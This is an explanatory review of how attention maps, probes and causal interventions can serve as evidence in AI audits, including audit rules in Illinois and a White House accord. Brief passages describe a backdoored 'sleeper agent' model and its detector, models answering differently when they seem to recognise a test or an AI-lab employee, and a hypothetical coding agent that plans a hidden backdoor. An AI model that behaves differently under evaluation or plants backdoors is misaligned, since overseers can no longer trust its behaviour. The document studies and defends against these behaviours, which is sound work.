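# Attention Analysis and Probing as Evidence in AI Audits

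## What attention maps, probes and interventions measure, and what an audit claims

Attention analysis and probing are methods for studying how language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, work internally. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next. To do this, it computes many layers of intermediate numbers. In attention analysis, researchers examine the weights the model uses to combine information from earlier tokens. In probing, they train a small classifier on the intermediate numbers and test whether it can predict a property such as a word's part of speech.

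Both methods belong to interpretability, the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers mostly asked linguistic questions. Attention visualisation spread after 2017 with the transformer, the design most current language models use. Safety researchers have since used both methods to look for knowledge or intentions that a model's output does not show.

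Auditors have reason to want such evidence because most of what they now have comes from behaviour. An evaluator typically gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, whose researchers varied the identity they presented to models but kept the tasks the same. Models tended to answer supposed employees of AI labs more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but this is no longer visible in newer models.

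An auditor with access to a model's internal state might avoid this problem, and might even be able to defend a statement such as "this model had no harmful plan". Whether attention maps and probes can support that statement depends on what each measures.

### One token through a transformer

Take the input "Someone who handles financial records is", which a capable model continues with "an accountant", and follow its last token, "is".

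The model first looks up a vector for "is", a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. This vector opens the residual stream at that position, a running sum to which every later component adds its output. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes

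h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. Researchers call the vector for one token at one layer a hidden state, or activation. Probes take hidden states as input, and interventions change them.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each head has learned matrices that turn the hidden state at every position into a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors. To update "is", the head compares the query q at that position with the key kᵢ of every token up to and including "is":

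sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ))

where t is the current position. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, which a further matrix O maps back to the width of the residual stream:

head output = O(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ)

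Suppose there were only three tokens, "records", "financial" and "handles", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax would give them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the mixture would come from the value vector at "records". An attention map is a grid of such weights, with a row for each token that gathers information and a column for each token that supplies it. A large model has many layers with many heads in each, and every head produces its own map, even for a short prompt.

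The attention weight is only one factor in the product. A weight of 0.67 on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, and O may map the weighted vector to a direction that no later component uses. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "records" also contains information from other tokens, which earlier heads have mixed in. In experiments, attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

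The MLP works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are learned and σ is a nonlinear function. In the original transformer, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Barez and colleagues describe MLPs as where models often transform features and retrieve facts. In the example, an MLP might turn a mixture of "handles", "financial" and "records" into something close to "accountant".

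After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If "an" has the highest probability, the model appends it to the text and runs again to predict the next token. Heads at the new position can still use the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Anything the model has computed in advance about its later output must be in the hidden states at those earlier positions, so researchers look for plans there.

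### Probes and their controls

A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is a hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each possible answer, b is a vector of offsets, and p is the list of resulting probabilities. For a yes-or-no property the formula reduces to a single direction w: the further h lies along w, the higher the probability of "yes". Some researchers replace W with a small MLP in order to catch properties that no straight line separates.

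To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and adjust W and b until the predictions fit the labels, leaving the model unchanged. They then measure the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used in training. This test can detect memorisation, but not a shortcut that works on both the training and test sets. For instance, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe trained to detect nouns may partly be detecting rare words.

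Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rather than its accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing yields 50% and perfect separation yields 100%. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and others built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The detector's direction was the average hidden state over one set of prompts minus the average over a contrasting set, for example a question about doing something dangerous followed by "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. Its AUROC was above 99%.

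The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that a detector flags at a given threshold. It matters separately from AUROC because AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, while a monitor in use runs at one. Given a million harmless transcripts and a hundred harmful ones, a detector that catches 90% of the harmful transcripts at a false-positive rate of 1% raises 10,090 alarms, of which 90 are real.

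High accuracy can also come from the probe rather than the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task, as long as the hidden states preserve the input. To address this, they introduced control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

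On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe scored almost the same on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. The MLP probe could therefore have memorized most of what it learned, which its accuracy on real tags doesn't show. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the usual way to limit what probes can learn, did not reliably raise selectivity.

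Controls can also change which layer appears to store a piece of information. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is easier to read off the first layer, which would help a probe on both the tagging task and the control task. An auditor trying to identify the layer that holds some information faces the same ambiguity.

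A probe's control has to test for the specific shortcut the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

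### Patching, ablation and steering

A probe does not change the model. Researchers test whether the model uses a piece of information by changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the output.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of 0.9 after an unfinished sentence about financial records, and 0.1 after "Someone who studies living organisms is", which calls for "a biologist". A researcher saves the hidden state at "is" in some layer of the first run, then inserts it at the same layer and position in the second. If the probability of "an" rises to 0.7, the patch has recovered (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of the difference between the runs. Researchers repeat this for every layer and position to trace the causal route from input to output.

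When patching a whole hidden state changes the output, it shows that something in that state matters but not what, because the two sentences differ in more than the profession. Researchers can narrow the test by patching only the part of the vector that lies along a probe's direction w. If the output still shifts, the model probably uses the information that the probe detects.

Ablation removes something. The crudest version sets an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. A finer one, known as amnesic probing, removes only the component along a probe's direction:

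h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

If the model performs worse after the information is removed, that information contributed to its performance, provided the removal did not damage anything else. Unchanged performance does not show that the information was unused, because a second copy of it or another pathway may have kept the behaviour going.

In steering, researchers add a vector to the hidden state, usually a multiple of a direction that represents a concept, and check whether the output moves towards that concept. A positive result shows that the direction can control the behaviour, but not that the model relied on it without steering.

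Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran interventions of this kind on sentences like the one about financial records, using Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first used transcoders, auxiliary networks that express each MLP's computation through a large set of features, most of which are zero on any given input. At the token "is", they found features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant". Setting those features to zero lowered performance where a model had correctly chosen "an", and multiplying them by five sharply raised performance where a model had wrongly chosen "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features produced no similar gain.

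Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that called for "a". "A" is more common than "an", and a model can get it right without looking ahead, so the noun features contributed little there. An auditor who had tested only those sentences would have found the features and concluded that the model didn't use them.

### Four claims an auditor might make

Suppose an auditor wants to know about X, the information "this conversation is a test". The methods above are relevant to four different statements about X.

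| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model attends to X | High attention weights on the tokens that carry X, such as "benchmark" in the prompt | Whether the value vectors pass X on, and whether later layers respond to it |
| X is decodable | A probe separates test from non-test conversations on held-out data and clearly beats its control task | Whether any later component takes the information up |
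| The model uses X | Patching, ablating or steering X changes the output in the predicted way | Whether the same holds for other prompts, and whether the intervention disturbed something else |
| X is absent | Probes and interventions at many layers and positions find nothing, although they do find X in a positive control, a case where it is known to be present | Whether the model holds X in a form that these tests cannot detect |

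None of these statements follows from the one above it. A hidden state can retain information from earlier processing that no later computation uses, so X may be decodable without affecting the output. X may also be decodable when no head puts much weight on a word that indicates it, because the model has inferred X from the style of the whole prompt.

Barez and colleagues accept probes for establishing that information is present, for triage, and for generating hypotheses to test by intervention. They reject concluding from low probe accuracy that a property is not encoded, and they also list evaluating alignment or safety from probing results as an inappropriate use. Taken literally, that last restriction would rule out much of what auditors want to do with probes. But they also defend the sleeper-agent detector, arguing that a safety filter has to raise an alarm but need not explain the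 mechanism behind it. The two positions are consistent if auditors treat a probe's alarm as a reason to investigate but don't clear a model just because the probe raised none.

Interventions are stronger evidence than probes, but they are also incomplete. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when activations from another run replace everything outside it. The circuits that researchers find are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically account for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. An auditor can often defend the claim that a model uses X through a particular route. It is much harder to defend the claim that the model uses X only through that route, and harder still to defend the claim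 that X is absent, because of the general problems with null results.

### What counts as a harmful plan

Several research groups have trained probes to predict a model's later output from its hidden states and treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that this standard is too weak. A model that always produces the same token, or one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but neither task requires planning.

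They define latent planning by two causal conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a token or concept that causes it to produce that token or concept more than one token later. The same representation must also cause the model to produce a context that fits what is coming. "An accountant" meets both conditions because the representation of "accountant" leads to the noun two tokens later and makes the model choose "an" before it.

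Their counterexample is "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may well have a representation of Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent the model from saying "Austin". But "is" would follow "Texas" either way. The representation causes the later word without shaping the words before it, so the second condition fails. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which probing can reveal, from "causally active planning sites", which only patching can establish.

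A harmful plan is a latent plan whose planned output is harmful. For example, a coding agent might represent a backdoor (a hidden point of entry) while writing line 10 of a program, then write the backdoor at line 200. The representation at line 10 is a harmful plan if it causes the backdoor and also shapes the lines in between, for instance by leading the model to import a library that nothing else in the program needs. The presence of a representation of backdoors at line 10 is not enough, because an instruction to avoid backdoors could also produce one.

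The definition is narrow in ways that affect what an audit could conclude. A model can do harm one step at a time without representing the outcome, so an auditor could truthfully report "no harmful plan" and miss the harm. A plan that the model writes out in its reasoning is not latent, and a reader can find it without these methods. Detecting a planned word such as "accountant" is also far from detecting a planned backdoor. Hanna and Ameisen's clearest results concern a single word two tokens ahead, and most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token. Barez and colleagues regard behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an open challenge.

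### What the rules on audits require

These distinctions now matter in practice because outside auditors are gaining a formal role. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) covers "large frontier developers," meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Civil penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

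Section 10 of the Act requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor examines the company and reports whether it has substantially complied, where it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The section does not mention activations, attention or probes, but it entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the task and requires the auditor to describe the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed.

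An audit could still involve evidence from model internals because of the developer's own statements. If a company commits in its framework to testing models with probes, the auditor has to check whether it did. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A published assurance that a model has no harmful plan could fall under that rule, and the auditor would then need to know which of the four claims the developer's evidence supports.

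The other new instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. It is voluntary and one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to let an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The four commitments do not mention model internals, and the accord specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that uses probes in its monitoring would presumably have to let the auditor test them, including their false-positive rate. In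 Europe, the AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them, NPR reports.

Neither Illinois's audit provisions nor the accord's commitments call for internal evidence, and auditors might not be able to obtain it. Probing and patching require access to hidden states, which auditors cannot get through a chat window. Krywko found no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, and Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told him that even a million documents are useless to an auditor who cannot talk to the staff. Auditors may also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, under an evaluation standard that describes at least 20 as often necessary.

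## Where attention weights and causal influence part

Attention maps are easy to read as explanations, but they may not show what caused a model's output. If a classifier labels a film review negative and its attention weights are highest on "waste", a reader might naturally conclude that "waste" led to the label. Three papers tested this inference in 2019 and reached different conclusions about how far it holds, partly because an explanation can be reasonable without describing how the model reached its output.

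### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Most of the models tested were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and update a hidden state at each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the hidden states, and an output layer used the resulting vector to make a prediction. The tasks included classifying reviews, news and hospital records, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

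To test the first condition, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used leave-one-out importance, which is the change in the prediction when the word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Depending on the dataset and class, the average τ was 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out importance. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

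Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts could lower τ because they contain many unimportant words, whose ranking is mostly noise. But the same noise should affect the other two measures, and their average τ with each other was still more than 0.2 higher than attention's with either.

The test of the second condition kept the trained model's hidden states and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the model gave a score of 0.01, near the negative end of the scale. Weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

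They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the model's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, the value when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. The search often came close to this maximum. Diabetes was an exception, because a few words in a patient's discharge summary are almost enough to determine the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

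In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever words those vectors represent. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again.

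Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the model still chose the same class. They then removed items one by one, from most to least attended, until the model's choice changed. They repeated this in the order given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. The attention order still did better than a random one, so they called attention a noisy predictor of importance.

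Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their experiments with replacement weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights by hand, separately for each text. A model learns its attention parameters together with all its others, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention offers one explanation among several possible ones, so finding another does not make the first false. The average film review in the dataset had 179 words, and a model that reduces 179 weights to a single score can reach the same score in many ways.

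Wiegreffe and Pinter supported this with four experiments. They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions in which every word had the same weight. On two news datasets, this hardly affected F1, a measure of accuracy on the positive class that runs from 0 to 1. F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news datasets because a model that barely uses attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

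Next they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much its attention maps vary from the starting point alone. For patients without diabetes, the maps differed considerably between runs, so the divergent maps Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising. For short film-review sentences, the maps changed little.

The third experiment transferred attention weights from the LSTM to a much simpler network that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes records, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. The order was the same on the other four datasets. The LSTM's weights are evidently higher for informative words, and they can improve a different model's performance.

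Finally, they trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention. On film reviews, one such model had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original maps and an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Trained models can therefore have very different maps and perform about equally well. But these maps were less extreme than the hand-made ones, and the simple network usually performed poorly when it used them. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.700 with these maps, against 0.863 with equal weights.

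Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation. A plausible explanation is one that a person would accept as a reason for the prediction, while a faithful one describes how the model reached it. They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, but that their own results should make researchers hesitate before treating an attention map as the one faithful account. Their third experiment shows that the LSTM attends to words that are informative about the label, which makes its maps plausible. It doesn't show that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words, which is what an auditor needs to know.

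Later critics also questioned the importance measures that attention had been compared with. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes work by Neely and others, who found little agreement among a range of these measures. Disagreement with gradients counts against attention only if gradients are fairly accurate measures of importance, and Jain and Wallace had declined to treat them as ground truth. This objection weakens the correlation results but does not affect Serrano and Smith's removal tests, because those directly measure changes in the model's decision. Chaszczewicz also cites Vashishth and others, who found attention more informative on other kinds of language task, and describes the debate as still open.

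### From recurrent networks to transformers

None of the three papers tested a transformer. Most of their models had a single attention layer, just before the output, and the output layer received only the weighted average. Some of Serrano and Smith's models had two attention layers, and they tested the last one. A transformer has many heads and a residual stream that bypasses them, so a single attention weight is a much smaller part of the computation, and the numbers from 2019 do not carry over.

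The explanation that both groups of critics offered also applies to transformers. An LSTM's hidden state at "waste" can contain information from every other word in the review, so a high weight there doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processed each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They also tried the scaled dot product, the attention formula that transformers use, and got broadly comparable results.

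Serrano and Smith saw the same pattern in models that attended directly to all the words of a text, often hundreds of them. When a recurrent network had mixed the words first, they often had to remove a large share of them before the decision changed. The decision changed after far fewer removals when each word had been mixed only with its two neighbours on either side, and after fewer still when the words had not been mixed at all.

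The attention heads in a transformer's first layer operate on vectors that each represent a single token, while heads in later layers operate on vectors that mix information from multiple tokens. Attention weights should therefore be easiest to interpret in the first layer, before most of the computation has taken place.

### How weights mislead in a transformer

Because multiplication by the matrix O is linear, a head's output can be split up token by token:

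head output = a₁(Ov₁) + a₂(Ov₂) + … + aₜ(Ovₜ)

Let u be the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of one particular output token. Leaving aside layer normalisation and everything that later layers do, token i contributes

cᵢ = aᵢ (u · Ovᵢ)

to that score through this head. An attention map shows aᵢ and omits the second factor.

Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1, A's vector would add 0.1 to the output score and B's would add 3.0. The actual contributions are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30. B therefore supplies about 77% of what the head adds to the score, even though A has nine times the attention weight.

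In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured how much the omitted factor varies. They ran BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words and reads text in both directions, on 992 Wikipedia passages. For every head and token, they computed the length of the transformed vector Ovᵢ, which typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average. That spread alone would distort attention maps only moderately, but it was systematic.

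BERT's input contains a separator token, which marks where one passage ends, and many heads give it a very large weight. The separator's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weight is high, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied weight by vector length, the separator's apparent importance mostly disappeared. They also found that rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). BERT thus gives common words less influence through vector length, which attention maps don't show.

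The method was tested on a German-to-English translation system, where the task was to match each English word to its German counterpart. Human annotators had marked the correct pairs. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%. Choosing the one with the longest weighted vector lowered it to 25.0%, better than one standard word-alignment program (28.4%) but worse than another (21.0%).

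Token position made an even larger difference. Those results came from the step when the English word had just entered the model as input. One step earlier, when the model was producing that word, the error rate in the best layer was 47.7% by weight and 41.4% by weighted vector. An auditor who reads the right head one token too early could therefore identify the wrong source.

Measuring vector length corrects attention maps for the size of the value vectors but not for their direction, which also determines their effect on the score. A long vector at right angles to u adds nothing to the score, and one that points away from u lowers it.

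The separator is an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight but passes on little information. A head's weights must sum to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to gather has to put its weight somewhere. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier work by Clark and others, who proposed that BERT puts this weight on the separator and found that changing the separator's weights did not affect the model's predictions. The short vectors support that account for BERT, but they do not show which tokens play the same role in current chat models.

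Sinks also complicate removal tests. Suppose A in the example is a sink. If a researcher sets A's weight to zero and rescales the remaining weight, as Serrano and Smith did, B's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 and the head's contribution rises from 0.39 to 3.0. If the researcher leaves B's weight at 0.1, the contribution falls only to 0.30. A seems crucial in the first test and nearly irrelevant in the second, and both results are right, because A adds little itself but its weight limits how much B can add.

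Later layers work with vectors that mix information from several tokens, so a head that puts most of its weight on a full stop may be collecting the content of the whole sentence. To find out where the information came from, a researcher would have to trace it back through every earlier layer.

Attention maps can exaggerate how much information mixes between tokens. In later work on models like BERT, Goro Kobayashi and co-authors also accounted for the residual stream and layer normalisation. They found that this mixing affected hidden states less than researchers had assumed, and suggest this may explain why discarding learned attention patterns often does little harm.

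**Feed-forward blocks.** The MLP that follows the attention heads can change how much each token's contribution matters. Suppose, for simplicity, that an MLP unit's only input is 0.09 from token A plus 0.30 from token B. The unit subtracts 0.35 from this input and outputs zero if the result is negative. With both tokens, it outputs 0.04. Removing either one reduces the output to zero, even though B contributed more than three times as much as A.

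**Compensation.** Ablation measures effects on the output directly, but duplicate pathways can hide them. Suppose a correct answer leads its nearest rival by 3 points, and two heads each add 2 points to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays the same and neither head appears necessary. Removing both reverses the answer. Serrano and Smith suspected similar redundancy among sentences, since any one of several may be enough to show that a question is about sports. Later heads may also supply what a removed head would have supplied. Removing heads in groups can expose duplicates if the researcher groups the right heads together.

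Developers can also train a model to rely on tokens that receive very little attention weight, so auditors cannot assume that an attention map is informative just because it was informative for an earlier model.

Attention maps can also be almost identical when a model behaves in opposite ways. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. Most failures occurred in the cases with the strongest pressure towards the word. In those cases, as the model chose its answer, its average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when it then used the word and 0.012 when it did not. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These are averages over all heads, so a few heads may have behaved differently, but nobody could have predicted the violations from the average map.

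### Weights over layers and the cost of removing them

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) compared weights with how much ablation hurt performance in a transformer that uses Block Attention Residuals. In this new design, the model learns how much weight to give each earlier stage of its own computation, whereas normally every layer's output enters the residual stream with a fixed weight of 1. The study tests the same inference from weight to importance that people draw from ordinary attention maps, but it does not test those maps themselves, because its weights apply to layers rather than tokens. The conditions seem favourable to the inference, since the weights directly set the mixture that each later component receives.

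Javadov used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch with this design. Each of 200 prompts listed key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key from four options. He sorted the earlier stages into four groups: the embedding (the vectors the model starts with), the current block of layers, the previous block, and all older blocks. He then set one group's weight to zero, rescaled the others, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. He did this separately for the inputs to attention and to MLPs.

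| Source | Average weight, attention | Cost of removal, attention | Average weight, MLP | Cost of removal, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Last completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

For the MLPs, the current block has more than twice the weight of the embedding, but removing it does about a fifth as much damage as removing the embedding. For attention, the older blocks have the largest weight, but removing them does not do the most damage. The last completed block receives 8 to 10% of the weight for both the MLPs and attention, and removing it makes no detectable difference.

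As a control, Javadov loaded a second model, an ordinary Qwen3 of the same size, into the new design with weights set by a formula. The current block received 0.840 of the weight on average, and nothing in the prompt could affect the weights. The weights alone would have given a researcher a neat picture of information flow, but that picture came entirely from the formula.

The gap between attention weights and causal influence in the trained model may partly reflect how Javadov measured and averaged the weights. He measured them at the final answer token, while his ablations selected sources and layers but not individual tokens, so they could also affect earlier positions. He also averaged the weights over all layers, although almost all of the performance drop from removing the embedding came from the first third. Weights for each layer and position might predict the performance drops better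 than these averages. The results come from one small model that answered 54% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Javadov adds that a source may still carry information even if removing it doesn't hurt performance, because other paths can substitute for it. He recommends treating average weights as a list of candidate pathways and using interventions to test which ones matter.

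### What an ablation shows about a head

Researchers often assign an attention head a role, such as selecting the operation in an arithmetic problem, when three tests succeed: removing the head damages the behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from its output, and restoring the output repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) adds a fourth test. If a head's output carries the instruction to add, copying that output into the model's run on a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

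Quirke studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. To find candidates, he removed heads one at a time and looked for damage to one kind of prompt but not the others. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt type, he found a set of five heads with a clearly selective effect.

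The fourth test gives a different result from the others for Qwen's clock-time heads. Removing all five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest loss on any other type of prompt was 0.486, a factor of about 1.6. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 6%. The head therefore acts while the model processes the question. A probe could also read information about the task from the head's output. By the usual standards, this was good evidence that the head helps choose the operation.

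Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The copied output carried something general about the prompt's context, not the operation. The head is in the model's first layer, where it can combine only the vectors of individual tokens, so it would be surprising if it held an abstract instruction to add.

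Eight of the heads and head sets in Quirke's main comparison had their effect mostly at the prompt tokens, and none passed the transfer test. Copying some states had almost no effect, and the controls matched the effects of copying others. Without those controls, some score changes would have looked like a transferred computation.

A head that fails this test may still have such a role, because its output may be meaningful only in combination with the rest of the original prompt. Quirke also checked whether his method could detect a transferable state at all. In Qwen, he added a vector known to represent a comparison task to prompts that did not specify the task, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Copying the state for addition into a subtraction prompt is also this harder kind of test, because the state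 has to override the prompt. His only positive control for that test came from a very small transformer that he had trained on addition and subtraction. He trained it from three random starting points, and only one of the resulting models formed a compact state that could override the prompt.

He therefore does not claim that the larger models lack transferable states. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and examined selected attention heads rather than MLPs or the residual stream as a whole.

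These results show that the claim that a model uses X covers several narrower claims, which need different evidence. An ablation is enough to show that removing a head changes the answer. To show that the head carries the decision to add, an auditor needs evidence that copying its output into another prompt transfers that decision, and that copying an output from a suitable control prompt does not have the same effect. The same standard would apply to a claim that a head carries a harmful plan.

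### Using attention maps to choose interventions

Attention maps are still useful because they take little compute to produce. A model computes every attention weight during a normal run, whereas patching requires a new run for each component. BERT has 144 heads, and Kobayashi and colleagues' passages averaged 122 tokens, so patching every head at every token would take 17,568 runs for a passage of average length. Current language models are far larger. Researchers can use a map to narrow the heads and tokens to a list they can test.

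Auditors can improve the list by ranking tokens and heads by contribution, using the value vectors as well as the weights. In the example above, a list based on weights alone would have put A before B. They can also add some heads with low weights to estimate how much the ranking misses. They can then remove the selected heads both singly and together. Quirke tested all 31 combinations within each of his sets of five. A single head dominated in Qwen's arithmetic, while other effects depended on several heads.

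A low attention weight on a word such as "benchmark" is also poor evidence that the word didn't affect the model's output, since it may have done so through other heads or through later tokens that carry information from it.

Some safety tools use attention patterns only for prediction, such as scoring prompts for harmfulness, and a correlation may be enough for that purpose. Finding where in a model its output is determined requires interventions, which can narrow the search to a few components, such as the five heads that carry rhyme information.

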